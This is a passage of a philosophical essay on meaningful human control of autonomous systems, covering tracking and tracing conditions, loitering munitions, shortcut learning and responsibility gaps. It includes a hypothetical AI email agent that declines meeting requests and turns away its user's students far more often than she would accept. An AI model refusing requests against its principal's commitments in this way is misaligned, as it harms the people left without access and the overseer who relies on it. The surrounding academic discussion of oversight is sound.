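The television viewer fails the third condition, because they would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost. When all four conditions hold, the belief *tracks* the fact, as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of a room.

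The third and fourth conditions are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen if things were different. The "if–then" of elementary logic is much weaker, because it counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. In that sense, "if there are children at the target, the system reports them" is true of every mission with no children at the target, even if the camera is off. The subjunctive version is false when the camera is off, because the system would not have reported children if they had been there.

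Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with a military system used to find out whether children are at a target. The system tracks the facts if it would indicate that children were present when they were, and would not when they weren't. It must also track the moral reasons of the relevant people and put them into effect. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, who might be legitimate targets, the reasons have changed and the system's behaviour should change too. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) write that a system tracks a reason if and only if a change in that reason would change what the system does.

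The loitering munition could fail in either respect. With only a radar receiver, it can't detect a family beside the radar. If engineers add a camera that reliably detects people but leave the targeting program unchanged, the munition tracks the fact that people are there, but it dives anyway, so it doesn't track the reason to spare them. If the engineers instead program it to abort whenever the camera detects a civilian, but the camera rarely detects civilians, the program includes the reason to spare them, but that reason has almost no effect on what the munition does.

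In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the robots of the time could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires and were not flexible enough to adjust to a changing battlefield. A robot that could tell civilians from soldiers would still need to tell uninvolved civilians from those who seemed to be taking part in armed resistance. They concluded that such a robot would not be under meaningful human control if it could start an attack without supervision in an unstructured environment.

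### The condition itself

Their first necessary condition for meaningful human control is that a "decision-making system" must respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances". This condition applies however many models, programs or devices separate a human from the final effects.

The "decision-making system" includes the operators and their displays as well as the machine. The reasons must be human, but not necessarily the operator's. They could belong to designers, legislators or others in the chain, so a car could stay within the speed limit when its owner wants to go faster and still meet the condition. Since somebody has to judge which moral reasons are "relevant", people who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a particular system satisfies it.

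The words "demonstrably and verifiably" are a surprising addition, because a system could presumably respond to reasons before anyone has proved that it does, just as a bridge can be strong before anyone inspects it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) adapts the condition to scientific instruments and keeps this demand, so a tool fails the tracking condition if scientists cannot establish that it follows the standards of their field. As an analysis of control, this seems to confuse having control with having evidence of it. The demand does make sense as a rule for engineers, because people who rely on an untested machine are taking a risk even if it happens to work.

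A system that fails the tracking condition is not under meaningful human control, even if it is efficient and achieves something morally worthwhile. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare its behaviour to that of a person acting under the influence of a phobia or a powerful drug.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

A system can be accurate without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in which a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs very accurately. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the program had learned to detect snow. The example illustrates the point even if no program ever made this mistake by accident.

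Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a program is tested on 500 photographs of wolves and 500 of huskies. 475 of the wolves are on snow and 25 are on grass, while 475 of the huskies are on grass and 25 are on snow. A program that labels every snowy picture "wolf" and every other picture "husky" gets 475 of each right, which is 95 per cent.

Now an editor swaps the backgrounds, putting the animals on snow onto grass and those on grass onto snow. Only 25 wolves are left on snow and only 25 huskies on grass. The program gets 50 of the 1,000 pictures right, or 5 per cent, although the animals haven't changed. A second program, which uses the animal's head and coat instead, is right 90 per cent of the time on any background.

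| Photographs | Program that detects snow | Program that examines the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backgrounds | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 90% |
| Backgrounds swapped | 5% | 90% |

The worse program, which detects snow, scores higher on ordinary photographs. If a share *q* of the photographs have swapped backgrounds, its accuracy is 0.95 − 0.90*q*, which falls below the other program's 0.90 once *q* is more than one in eighteen. An engineer who tested only on ordinary photographs would choose the worse program, with no warning of how badly it could do elsewhere.

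The snow detector fails Nozick's third condition because it would still label the animal "wolf" if it were a husky on snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that to track wolves, a system must give the right answer for wolves and for other animals in a great variety of possible situations. The second program comes much closer to this, despite its lower score on the ordinary test.

Ratti calls errors of this sort shortcuts. For example, a neural network might sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information left in the images by mistake. He adds that scientists find shortcuts hard to anticipate because they often can't express in human concepts what a network is using. They might never think to swap the backgrounds because they don't know that the background matters.

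The munition's radar signal could be a shortcut too. Suppose that engineers test it on a military range, where every radar is a lawful target and no civilian is ever nearby. Every matching signal there comes from something we have good reason to destroy, so the munition gets a perfect score. In the valley, a matching signal can come from a radar we don't have good reason to destroy, and the munition responds only to the signal.

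### Which situations count

No system responds correctly in every imaginable situation, so a definition of tracking must limit which situations count. Philosophers often read a subjunctive conditional as a claim about the possible situations most like the actual one. A husky on snow, for example, is a small departure from a husky on grass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a "great variety" of situations, which suggests a wider range, but they also hold that the relevant reasons depend on the setting. A self-driving car should always be able to obey the rules of the road, and sometimes unwritten conventions that protect other road users, though perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. It need not be able to obey the law of war. A care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

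Tests should therefore cover situations that could reasonably arise where people use the system, including rare ones. In a valley with a village, for example, a civilian could obviously be near a radar, but tests on a range without civilians would not cover that situation.

Testing decisions one at a time may also be too narrow. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a decent reason, because she is already busy, the person is unfamiliar, or the topic is minor. But her students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent turns them away far more often than it does journalists or collaborators. She is committed to mentoring her students and would have objected to this pattern, but no single refusal would have revealed it.

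The paper borrows Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between *proximal* and *distal* reasons. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to decline a particular meeting, are close to a specific action. Distal reasons, such as a plan, a value or the duties of a role, are broader and more remote. An agent can track the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track the distal ones.

Baum and colleagues propose that the woman write what they call a normative agenda before the agent starts work. It would state the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values and commitments that apply when the rules don't cover a case, and when the agent must hand a matter back to her. She would then inspect the agent's record and revise the agenda. Because the agenda is useless if the agent ignores it, they also require that the agent's behaviour change when the agenda changes.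 She could test this by raising the priority of students in the agenda and checking whether the agent refuses fewer of them.

She couldn't, however, turn the agenda into a complete list of rules. She may be entitled to ignore unsolicited requests from the press, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues think moral reasons generally work this way, so a fact that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another. If they are right, no finite set of test cases can guarantee that a system tracks moral reasons, although a varied set can still expose many failures.

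### Where to set the threshold

Many modern systems give probabilities rather than certainties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that such systems can still meet the tracking condition, but people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for a given purpose. They do not propose a figure. People would have to set at least two thresholds, one for when the system acts and another for how reliable it must be before anyone uses it.

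For the decision to act, suppose that the munition's software estimates a probability *p* that civilians are beside a radar. Let *H* be the moral cost of striking if they are there, and *M* the cost of holding back if they are not. The expected cost of striking is *pH*, and the expected cost of holding back is (1 − *p*)*M*. On this reckoning the munition should strike only if

*p* < *M* / (*M* + *H*).

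The limit is 1 per cent if killing the civilians would be 99 times as bad as missing the radar, and 0.1 per cent if it would be 999 times as bad. Software can estimate *p*, but the ratio of *H* to *M* is a moral judgement that a person must make. If a commander decides that the strike matters less and raises the ratio, the munition should hold back more often, as a system that tracks his reasons would. Article 36 would probably object to the whole procedure, since it denied that any formula could weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

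The other threshold concerns two kinds of error, which a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish. A system that fails Nozick's third condition gives false alarms by reporting civilians who aren't there, while one that fails the fourth doesn't detect civilians who are present. A munition that always aborted would never fail to abort when a civilian was present, but it would be useless to the army. One that never aborted would give no false alarms, but it would kill any civilians beside the radars it attacked.

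Someone who responds well to reasons on average may also be unable to recognise a particular one. Todd and Tognazzini imagine a man called Tony who recognises everybody's pain as a reason not to slap them, except yours. He slaps you to amuse his friends. His responses form a fairly regular pattern, and Fischer and Ravizza allow for some mistakes, so he seems to have guidance control. Yet it would be unfair to blame him for slapping you, because he could not recognise the reason that actually applied. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that his pattern is too odd to count, they must also excuse him when he slaps Jessica, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to. One repair Todd and Tognazzini consider is to require that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present.

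Machines can have the same defect. Suppose that engineers stage 1,000 trials with a civilian near a radar, and the munition holds back in 980 of them, a success rate of 98 per cent. Suppose also that the civilian was lying down in the 20 failures and in no other trial. The munition then does not track the moral reason to hold back when the person near the radar is lying down. Todd and Tognazzini suggest testing reliability separately for each kind of situation that matters, and not only on average. The words "relevant in the circumstances" in the 2018 definition point towards the same repair.

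It is also unclear whether tracking is all-or-nothing. Ratti raises this doubt about the 2018 account, and in his own version control increases as a system meets the conditions more fully. A scale lets engineers rank designs, but a commander deciding whether to launch also needs to know how much control is enough. The theory of guidance control doesn't set a threshold either, since Fischer and Ravizza leave it to judgement how much regularity a responsible person must show.

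### Changing the surroundings

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present separate lanes for driverless vehicles as a way to meet the tracking condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. The lanes are good engineering, but it is less clear that they count as tracking, because the vehicle would respond no better than before if a cyclist did get into the lane.

Suppose that, in the wolf example, a zookeeper keeps every wolf on snow and every husky on grass. The program, which detects snow, will then be right every time. If removing the difficult cases is enough for tracking, the program now tracks wolves. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduced it as a program that tracks the wrong property, and the zookeeper hasn't changed the program.

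One solution is to apply the tracking condition to the keeper and the program together. The program still detects only snow, but the keeper knows which animals are wolves and moves them accordingly. If a new wolf arrived, the keeper would put it on snow and the program would identify it correctly, so together they track wolves. The original photographs had no keeper, and the link between wolves and snow was just a feature of that set of photographs.

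Road planners also respond to a moral reason on the vehicle's behalf when they separate the lanes *because* cyclists might be hurt and would move the barrier if cyclists began to use another route. The definition allows this because it does not limit how many layers may separate a person from the effects. But the arrangement tracks the reason only while somebody maintains it. If the barrier falls down and nobody notices, the vehicle will carry on as before and the cyclists will no longer be protected.

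In the valley, a rule that keeps the munition away from houses would make it respond to one reason to spare the villagers, but through a map rather than its sensors. The map protects them only where the commander expects them to be, so it would not protect a shepherd who stops to talk to a radar crew a mile from the village.

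## Tracing: a person must understand the system and answer for it

The other half of the 2018 definition is tracing. A system meets this condition if its behaviour leads back to at least one human who can understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. For example, a map that keeps the munition away from houses protects the villagers only if somebody knows what the munition would do near a house and thinks it is their job to draw the map.

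### Making a mechanism one's own

Tracing develops the other part of Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, the ownership condition, which requires that the process behind an action be the person's own. A person makes a process their own by taking responsibility for it, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise in three parts:

- The person sees that their decisions have effects in the world.
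- They see that others may have moral reactions towards them, such as blame, because of those effects.
- They base both of these views on their evidence in an appropriate way.

Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this sense, because they know others will hold them to account, but a victim of brainwashing has not, because the reasons guiding their behaviour are someone else's.

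On this account, a person who never thinks of themselves as answerable seems to escape all responsibility. The version for machines mostly avoids this problem because it also counts people who are in a position to understand that they are answerable, even if they don't.

### The drunk driver and the pilot

Theorists of responsibility already used the word "tracing" for a slightly different idea. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) describes a man who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then his reflexes are too poor for him to avoid it. He is still responsible, and his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, because he had control over that choice and should have known where it might lead. If somebody had secretly drugged a driver's tea or tampered with the brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

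Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases with many people and with machines that make some of the decisions, drawing on van den Hoven's earlier work about pilots. A collision avoidance system steers an aircraft away from another that is dangerously close. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, but they may override it in some cases, such as when the other pilot is obviously overriding their own system.

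Suppose a pilot needs to override the system to avoid a collision and only then finds that they can't. Van den Hoven holds that pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have somebody check for them, whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. If this pilot could have checked and didn't, responsibility for the collision traces back to that failure.

No pilot can check everything, so pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people did not do their part, responsibility may trace back to them, and the pilot may be blameless. Designers have a matching duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty. The owner of the self-driving car should find out what the software handles badly before relying on it, and its designers should make that information easy to find rather than mention it only deep in a long manual.

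A pilot who forgets to check is a harder case than one who decides not to, because there may be no choice to trace the responsibility back to. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* discusses such people, including those who forget a dog in a hot car, and offers a tracing view of their responsibility.

### The condition and its two parts

Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, the tracing condition requires at least one who

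- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

Part (b) comes from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of ownership. Part (a) matters more for machines than for ordinary actions, because adults usually know what their own limbs can do but may have no idea what a munition can do.

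We trace Dan's responsibility back after he has hit somebody, but the tracing condition applies before anything goes wrong. It aims to prevent harm as well as to assign blame. An inspector could check whether a suitable person exists while the munition is still in storage.

The wording "in a position to understand" is better suited to assigning blame than to preventing harm. A commander who throws away the briefing was in a position to understand the munition, so he meets part (a) as written and it is fair to blame him. But the villagers are no safer than if nobody had written the briefing. As a rule for designers and armies, the condition should require actual understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do ask for "a sound understanding" of what the weapons can and cannot do when they discuss commanders.

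### When everyone means well

The tracing condition can fail even when the people who built the system know its limits and nobody intends to misuse it. In one case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, the programmers are well aware of what a weapon can't do but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume commanders will take that responsibility. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do.

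Suppose the programmers of the loitering munition know that it often mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one. Nobody asks them about it, and they regard the choice of where to fly it as the army's responsibility. The commander once saw the munition ignore a weather radar in a demonstration and believes it always will. He would accept the blame for civilian deaths without argument. He launches the munition, and it dives at a weather station.

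Let *U*(*x*) mean that *x* understands what the system can do, and *A*(*x*) that *x* understands that they must answer for it. Using ∃ for "there is someone", we can say of this case that

∃*x* *U*(*x*) and ∃*y* *A*(*y*).

The programmers make the first half true and the commander the second. Tracing requires the stronger claim that one person meets both parts:

∃*x* (*U*(*x*) and *A*(*x*)).

The same person must meet both conditions because neither kind of understanding prevents the harm alone. The programmers had a reason to stop the launch but thought it was not their responsibility, while the commander knew it was his but had no reason to stop. A telephone call between them might have saved the weather station without any change to the munition.

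Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that there is "arguably" a responsibility gap in such a case, and they are right to hedge. They hold that designers must make systems easy to check, so programmers who kept quiet about weather radars may well be to blame for their silence. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who look for blame in earlier failures to prevent harm, would probably agree. But the munition was still outside meaningful human control during its flight, since finding someone to blame later doesn't mean that anybody was in a position to prevent the strike.

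### How close to the attack

Some critics of autonomous weapons want a human to decide on lethal force much later than the launch. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that we have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined, "in each and every case", that the force is morally and legally legitimate. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, wants a human to decide "at or very near the time of the lethal impact".

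Two lawyers, Schmitt and Thurnher, held that humans are always involved in the decision because humans build and program the weapons. O'Connell replies that the time between programming and killing is the critical issue, and that someone who programmed a computer months or years before an operation is no longer meaningfully involved in the killing. The law allows killing only where it is necessary, which depends on the circumstances, and she thinks that even a lawful killing requires an act of conscience.

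Roorda (2016) thought that proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, could make this late decision unnecessary. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, he argued that commanders who follow the procedures will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, their decision is culpable, and responsibility clearly traces back to them.

This leaves out the commander who follows every procedure and is still wrong about the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in the place where it will be used, and how much supervision the mission needs. The general must also know whether staff could switch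 the weapon off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. A procedure can require a general to assess all of this without making them able to do so. People who depend on computers for their decisions may also come to feel less responsible for the results, which threatens part (b).

Even so, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance. They add that people's legal and social roles help determine who can fairly answer for an outcome. They share Asaro's doubts about letting the robots of 2018 attack unsupervised. In effect, they treat a late human decision as necessary for some weapons in some places, but not as part of the definition of control.

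This compromise is sensible if the interval matters only because the facts can change. Two hours over empty sea may be less risky than ten minutes over a valley where a shepherd can walk up to a radar. But it doesn't fully answer O'Connell, who wants somebody to exercise their conscience over the particular killing, because a commander who approves attacks on every radar in a valley has not done that.

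A person who makes a late decision may be frightened or exhausted. Heller (2023) argues that biases, negative emotions and physical limits distort human decisions, particularly in dangerous and uncertain situations such as combat. Someone who decides at headquarters may think more clearly, but with older information.

Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) questions the focus on one person at one moment. Ekelhof looked at how armed forces select and attack targets, and described control as distributed across the organisation. Analysts may identify a target, lawyers review it, planners choose a weapon, a commander approves the strike and a pilot carries it out. A pilot who drops a guided bomb through cloud using other people's coordinates is closest to the impact but may know the least about what is there. Adding a human near the moment of attack may therefore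 add little control.

Yet distributed control also makes it more likely that an organisation will have all the relevant knowledge without any one member having enough of it. The tracing condition allows this division of labour as long as what the engineers and analysts know reaches somebody who must answer for the strike.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command" for more advanced systems. They think the current term assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They cite Australian military doctrine, in which command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do to carry out orders. Many Western armed forces say they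 practise *mission command*, in which a commander sets the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to proceed.

Their criticism fits Asaro and O'Connell better than the 2018 account, which allows any number of devices between a person and the effects. The comparison with subordinates is also imperfect, because a munition, unlike a lieutenant, can't object to an order or later answer for how it was carried out. The commander therefore can't pass any responsibility down to it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

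*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), an earlier proposal, is more specific about how commanders could come to understand a system. Devitt starts from the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before anybody deploys an autonomous system, her "advance control directive" would set out what the system may do. The people who authorise the directive would first work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers would slow down the simulation of a cyber defence that normally acts too fast to follow, and speed up the simulation of an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for long periods.

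This would help with both parts of the tracing condition, since the people who sign the directive would have learned what the system does and agreed to answer for it. The medical analogy is weaker on consent, because a patient's directive concerns what doctors will do to that patient, while a commander's concerns what a weapon will do to other people.

### How much a person must foresee

Dan could foresee that drinking might lead to a crash, but people can't always foresee the results of their earlier choices. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that this is a problem for many theories of responsibility. In one of his examples, Jeff decides at fifteen that girls prefer jerks and sets out to become one. He succeeds so well that, as a middle-aged manager, he lays off employees in a despicable way. Suppose he can no longer behave better. We still blame him, although at fifteen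 he couldn't have foreseen the layoffs. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise what a responsible person has to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether the outcome was foreseeable depends on how we describe it. Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire those employees on that day, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. They think this is enough to hold him responsible. Similarly, someone who gets drunk and then drives can be responsible for hitting a pedestrian without having foreseen which pedestrian they would hit.

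Engineers need a reply of this kind for systems that learn, since they can't list every mistake in advance. But the description of a possible mistake can be too broad. Anyone who launches a weapon can foresee that it might harm the wrong person. If that were enough, a commander who knew only that the munition explodes would meet part (a). A better standard requires a description narrow enough to suggest a precaution. "It may make mistakes" is too broad, but "It may mistake a weather radar for a military one" is narrow enough, because the commander can check the map for weather stations.

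Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, points out that Jeff *decided* to become a jerk. Other people drift into a bad character without any moment when the danger should have been obvious. Shabo suggests, as a possible compromise, that foresight is necessary in cases like drunk driving but not in some of these gradual cases.

The car owner's attention might fade in the same way. Over months of uneventful driving, she might watch the road a little less each week without ever deciding to stop supervising. The manufacturer can foresee this better than she can, because it can study many drivers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask designers to investigate whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part in practice, and suggest new training and licences where they are not. If the manufacturer ignores evidence that drivers' attention fades, some of the responsibility for a cyclist's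 injury traces back to the people who gave drivers a task they could not keep up.

Other philosophers would abandon tracing as a theory of blame. Agule, in *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*, argues that if Odysseus's incapacity had led him to do something wrong, he would have been unlucky but not blameworthy. Matt King explains cases like Dan's entirely by recklessness or negligence. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) opposes King's view. The tracing condition could survive even if Agule and King are right, because it requires someone who understands the system and must answer for it when they decide to use it. If that decision is reckless, it is already wrong when they make it.

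It is harder to say whether anyone can understand a learned system well enough. Part (a) concerns what the system can do, and people can often know this without knowing how it works. A dog handler can predict a great deal about a dog without knowing any neuroscience. But this knowledge comes from observation, which can mislead, as it would an engineer who tested the wolf program only on ordinary photographs. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns. Baum and colleagues think that AI agents make the tracing condition demanding in ways not anticipated when it was first formulated.

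One response is to use a learned system only in conditions that tests have covered, and to treat all other conditions as unknown. Baum and colleagues also propose strict moral answerability, under which the person who deploys an agent must answer for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. The research leader whose agent kept turning her students away would owe them an explanation even if she could not have predicted the pattern. This gives the students someone to turn to, but answerability alone does not show that she had control, because a person can owe an explanation for a system they never understood.

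### One person may be too few, or the wrong one

Suppose the engineer who best understands the munition left the company last year. She knows its limits, feels responsible for it and would accept blame, but has no say over any launch. Because she is part of the weapon's design history, she seems to meet both parts of the condition. The condition should therefore also require that the person can act on what they know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven presumably intend this, since they want people who can take active steps to prevent harm.

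Finding one answerable person does not excuse the others. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's act, and so causes it, can be fully but not solely to blame for it. Most failures with autonomous systems come from carelessness rather than intent, but the same seems true of them. If two mechanics each skip the same check, it would be odd to say that each is only half to blame.

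An organisation may also choose the wrong person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when a complex system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. The pilots are easy to blame, even though automation had left them with little practice for such a situation and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

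A requirement that some human be responsible could make this worse, because it gives organisations a reason to appoint one, and the operator who watches the munition on a screen would be an obvious choice. But naming the operator does not satisfy the tracing condition if they were never in a position to understand the munition. Part (b) also refers to *legitimate* moral reactions, and blaming people for what they could not control is not legitimate.

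This requirement protects the operator only if somebody checks what they knew and could do. A signed form saying they understand the system is poor evidence that they do. If the owner of the car had only a second to react before it hit the cyclist, we would have to look further back, to whoever decided that a second was long enough for a driver to take over.

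## Whose reasons count: control relative to the people affected

Suppose an inquiry identifies the person who decided that one second was long enough for a driver to take over. She understood the car and accepts the blame, so the tracing condition is met. The car may still have taken no account of the cyclist. Whether it did depends on whose reasons it had to track, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open.

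Their definition requires only that these people be human, and the driver need not be among them. In their view, a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals, because such control is necessary but not sufficient for a good system. They call this control "context- and norm-dependent", since the setting and its norms determine which people count, which of their reasons count, and how reliably the system must respond to those reasons. Designers therefore have to identify the relevant people first.

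### Control as a relation

The sentence "this car is under meaningful human control" is incomplete, rather like "the station is near". A complete version has five places to fill:

> System *S* is under meaningful human control relative to group *G*, for reasons *R*, in context *C*, to degree *d*.

For the self-driving car, *S* includes the owner as well as the software. *G* might be the owner alone, *R* his wish to arrive on time, *C* a dry motorway in daylight, and *d* nine times in ten. Changing any of these may change the answer. The same car could meet the test for its owner but not for cyclists, or on a motorway but not in a village.

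*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving-simulator study, uses the term "moral operational design domain" for the context in which an automated car should track the reasons that humans have set. When the car leaves that domain, it should hand control and responsibility properly to a person. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019), Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria for how much control there is, not only as conditions that a system meets or fails.

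Control *relative to* a group *G* differs from control *by* that group because the relation describes only tracking. Tracing requires somebody who understands the system and answers for it, and that person need not belong to *G*. A car that reliably brakes for children responds to a reason that concerns children, but no child controls the car or should answer for a crash.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

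On the relative-to-stakeholders view, a system is under meaningful human control only relative to particular people whose reasons it tracks. This view has several supporters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that more than one agent can have meaningful control of a system, and that an agent can be a company, a society or a state. Veluwenkamp (2022) defines an agent as having meaningful control in a given context if they have the kind of control that makes them morally responsible in that context. According to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, control of an automated car may be spread among the government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver.

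A stronger claim, called the inclusion claim here, is that the people a system affects *must* be among those whose reasons it tracks. None of these works states it outright. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio come closest, concluding that vehicles should respond to some reasons of "other agents in society", as reflected in moral and legal norms. But they add that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a particular system should track.

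Other writers give affected people a role without saying that control requires one. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) lists users, developers, non-users, other stakeholders and society among those who may lose control of AI. Baum and colleagues want affected stakeholders to contribute when the research leader inspects her AI agent's record, but she still writes the agenda the agent follows. The inclusion claim is therefore one possible reading of the theory, and it needs an argument, whose success depends on what counts as a reason.

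### From near intentions to distant norms

In 1985 John Michon divided driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control, ranging from choosing a route to turning the wheel. On this engineering view, a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too easy to satisfy. Someone who only sets a destination would count as in control, even if they don't understand the processes that take them there. The software would also count as a controller, although nobody can hold it responsible.

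They instead propose a scale of reasons, taken from the philosophy of action. When a car steers right, its driver may want to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work, and all of these explain the same movement. The scale orders such reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. Distal (distant) reasons affect its behaviour only through proximal (near) ones. Only the order matters, so although a vehicle on Mars may respond to someone on Earth about 14 minutes late, the intention to steer round a crater is still nearer than the plan for the whole journey. Laws and social norms are at the far end, beyond any individual's plans.

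Who counts depends on how far along the scale we look. At the near end, usually only the driver counts. In the fatal crash of 2016, the car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it responded to his near intentions. It didn't respond to his more distant plan to arrive safely, because it detected neither the lorry nor the fact that he wasn't ready to intervene. A better system would have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful control. Further along the scale, governments count too, and with them other road users whom the law protects.

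They illustrate the scale with a simple policy. The car rules out any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then responds to the nearest reason left. Lucy, one of their two invented drivers, is driving by hand in fog when her car swerves round a wreck she hasn't seen. It swerves because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and tries to drive past. Because a legal duty to rescue outranks everything John wants, his car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to get out and help.

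The victims count in John's case, but only because a norm requires drivers to rescue them. In a country without such a norm, the same policy would let John drive on. Distance is also a poor guide to importance. A plan to reach work by nine is more distant than an intention to brake for a cyclist now, so the policy would favour the plan unless an even more distant norm protected the cyclist. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer this policy only as an example and say other policies might give drivers more freedom. Designers can use the scale to list the people whose reasons might matter, but not to decide whose reasons should prevail.

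### Reasons that move people and reasons that ought to

Veluwenkamp finds a different ambiguity in the tracking condition, between motivating and normative reasons. A *motivating* reason is the reason for which somebody acts, which he takes to be a mental state, such as a belief together with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anybody notices it. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

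People can be wrong about their reasons in two ways. A commander might wrongly believe that nobody lives near a radar, or he might know that a family lives there and fail to see why that matters. A munition that tracked his motivating reasons would reproduce either mistake.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind it does. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason, her desire for the drug, but she is unable to act on the good reasons she has to stop. If this is why she isn't in control, then a machine that responds only to what its user happens to want isn't under meaningful control either. He therefore objects to accounts on which engineers should track intentions and plans.

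This is a good argument, but it relies on a disputed view of normative reasons. Some philosophers hold that a person's reasons always depend on what that person cares about, so an owner who cares nothing for cyclists might have no reason to spare them. Some of these philosophers try to avoid this result by saying that everyone would have the same motivations in some ideal condition. Veluwenkamp replies that designers should then track these ideal motivations and still ignore the actual ones.

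Both near and distant reasons can be of either kind, as Veluwenkamp and Baum and colleagues point out. Together the two distinctions give four different answers about who counts on a road with a cyclist:

| | Reasons that move people | Reasons that people ought to act on |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | The owner, who wants to overtake now | The cyclist too, because she is wobbling and the owner ought to wait |
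| **Distant** | The owner, who plans to be at work by nine, and the transport ministry, which wants traffic to flow | Everyone whom traffic on that road could seriously harm, whether or not the owner or the ministry cares |

Normative reasons raise a separate difficulty because it may be unclear whose reasons they are. Suppose a man should visit his mother because she is *his* mother. Philosophers call this reason agent-relative because it is his in particular. If he should visit her only because the visit would produce happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, because anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason to do so. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

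Now suppose that the reason to spare the cyclist is agent-neutral. The owner, the engineer and the transport minister all have it. If the car brakes for her, this doesn't show which of them is responsible for the car. Yet Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want to find out who controls a system by identifying whose reasons it tracks. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

- Deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would rule out many widely held moral theories.
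- Return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and give up the support of the theory of responsibility.
- Stop using tracking to assign responsibility, and leave that job to tracing.

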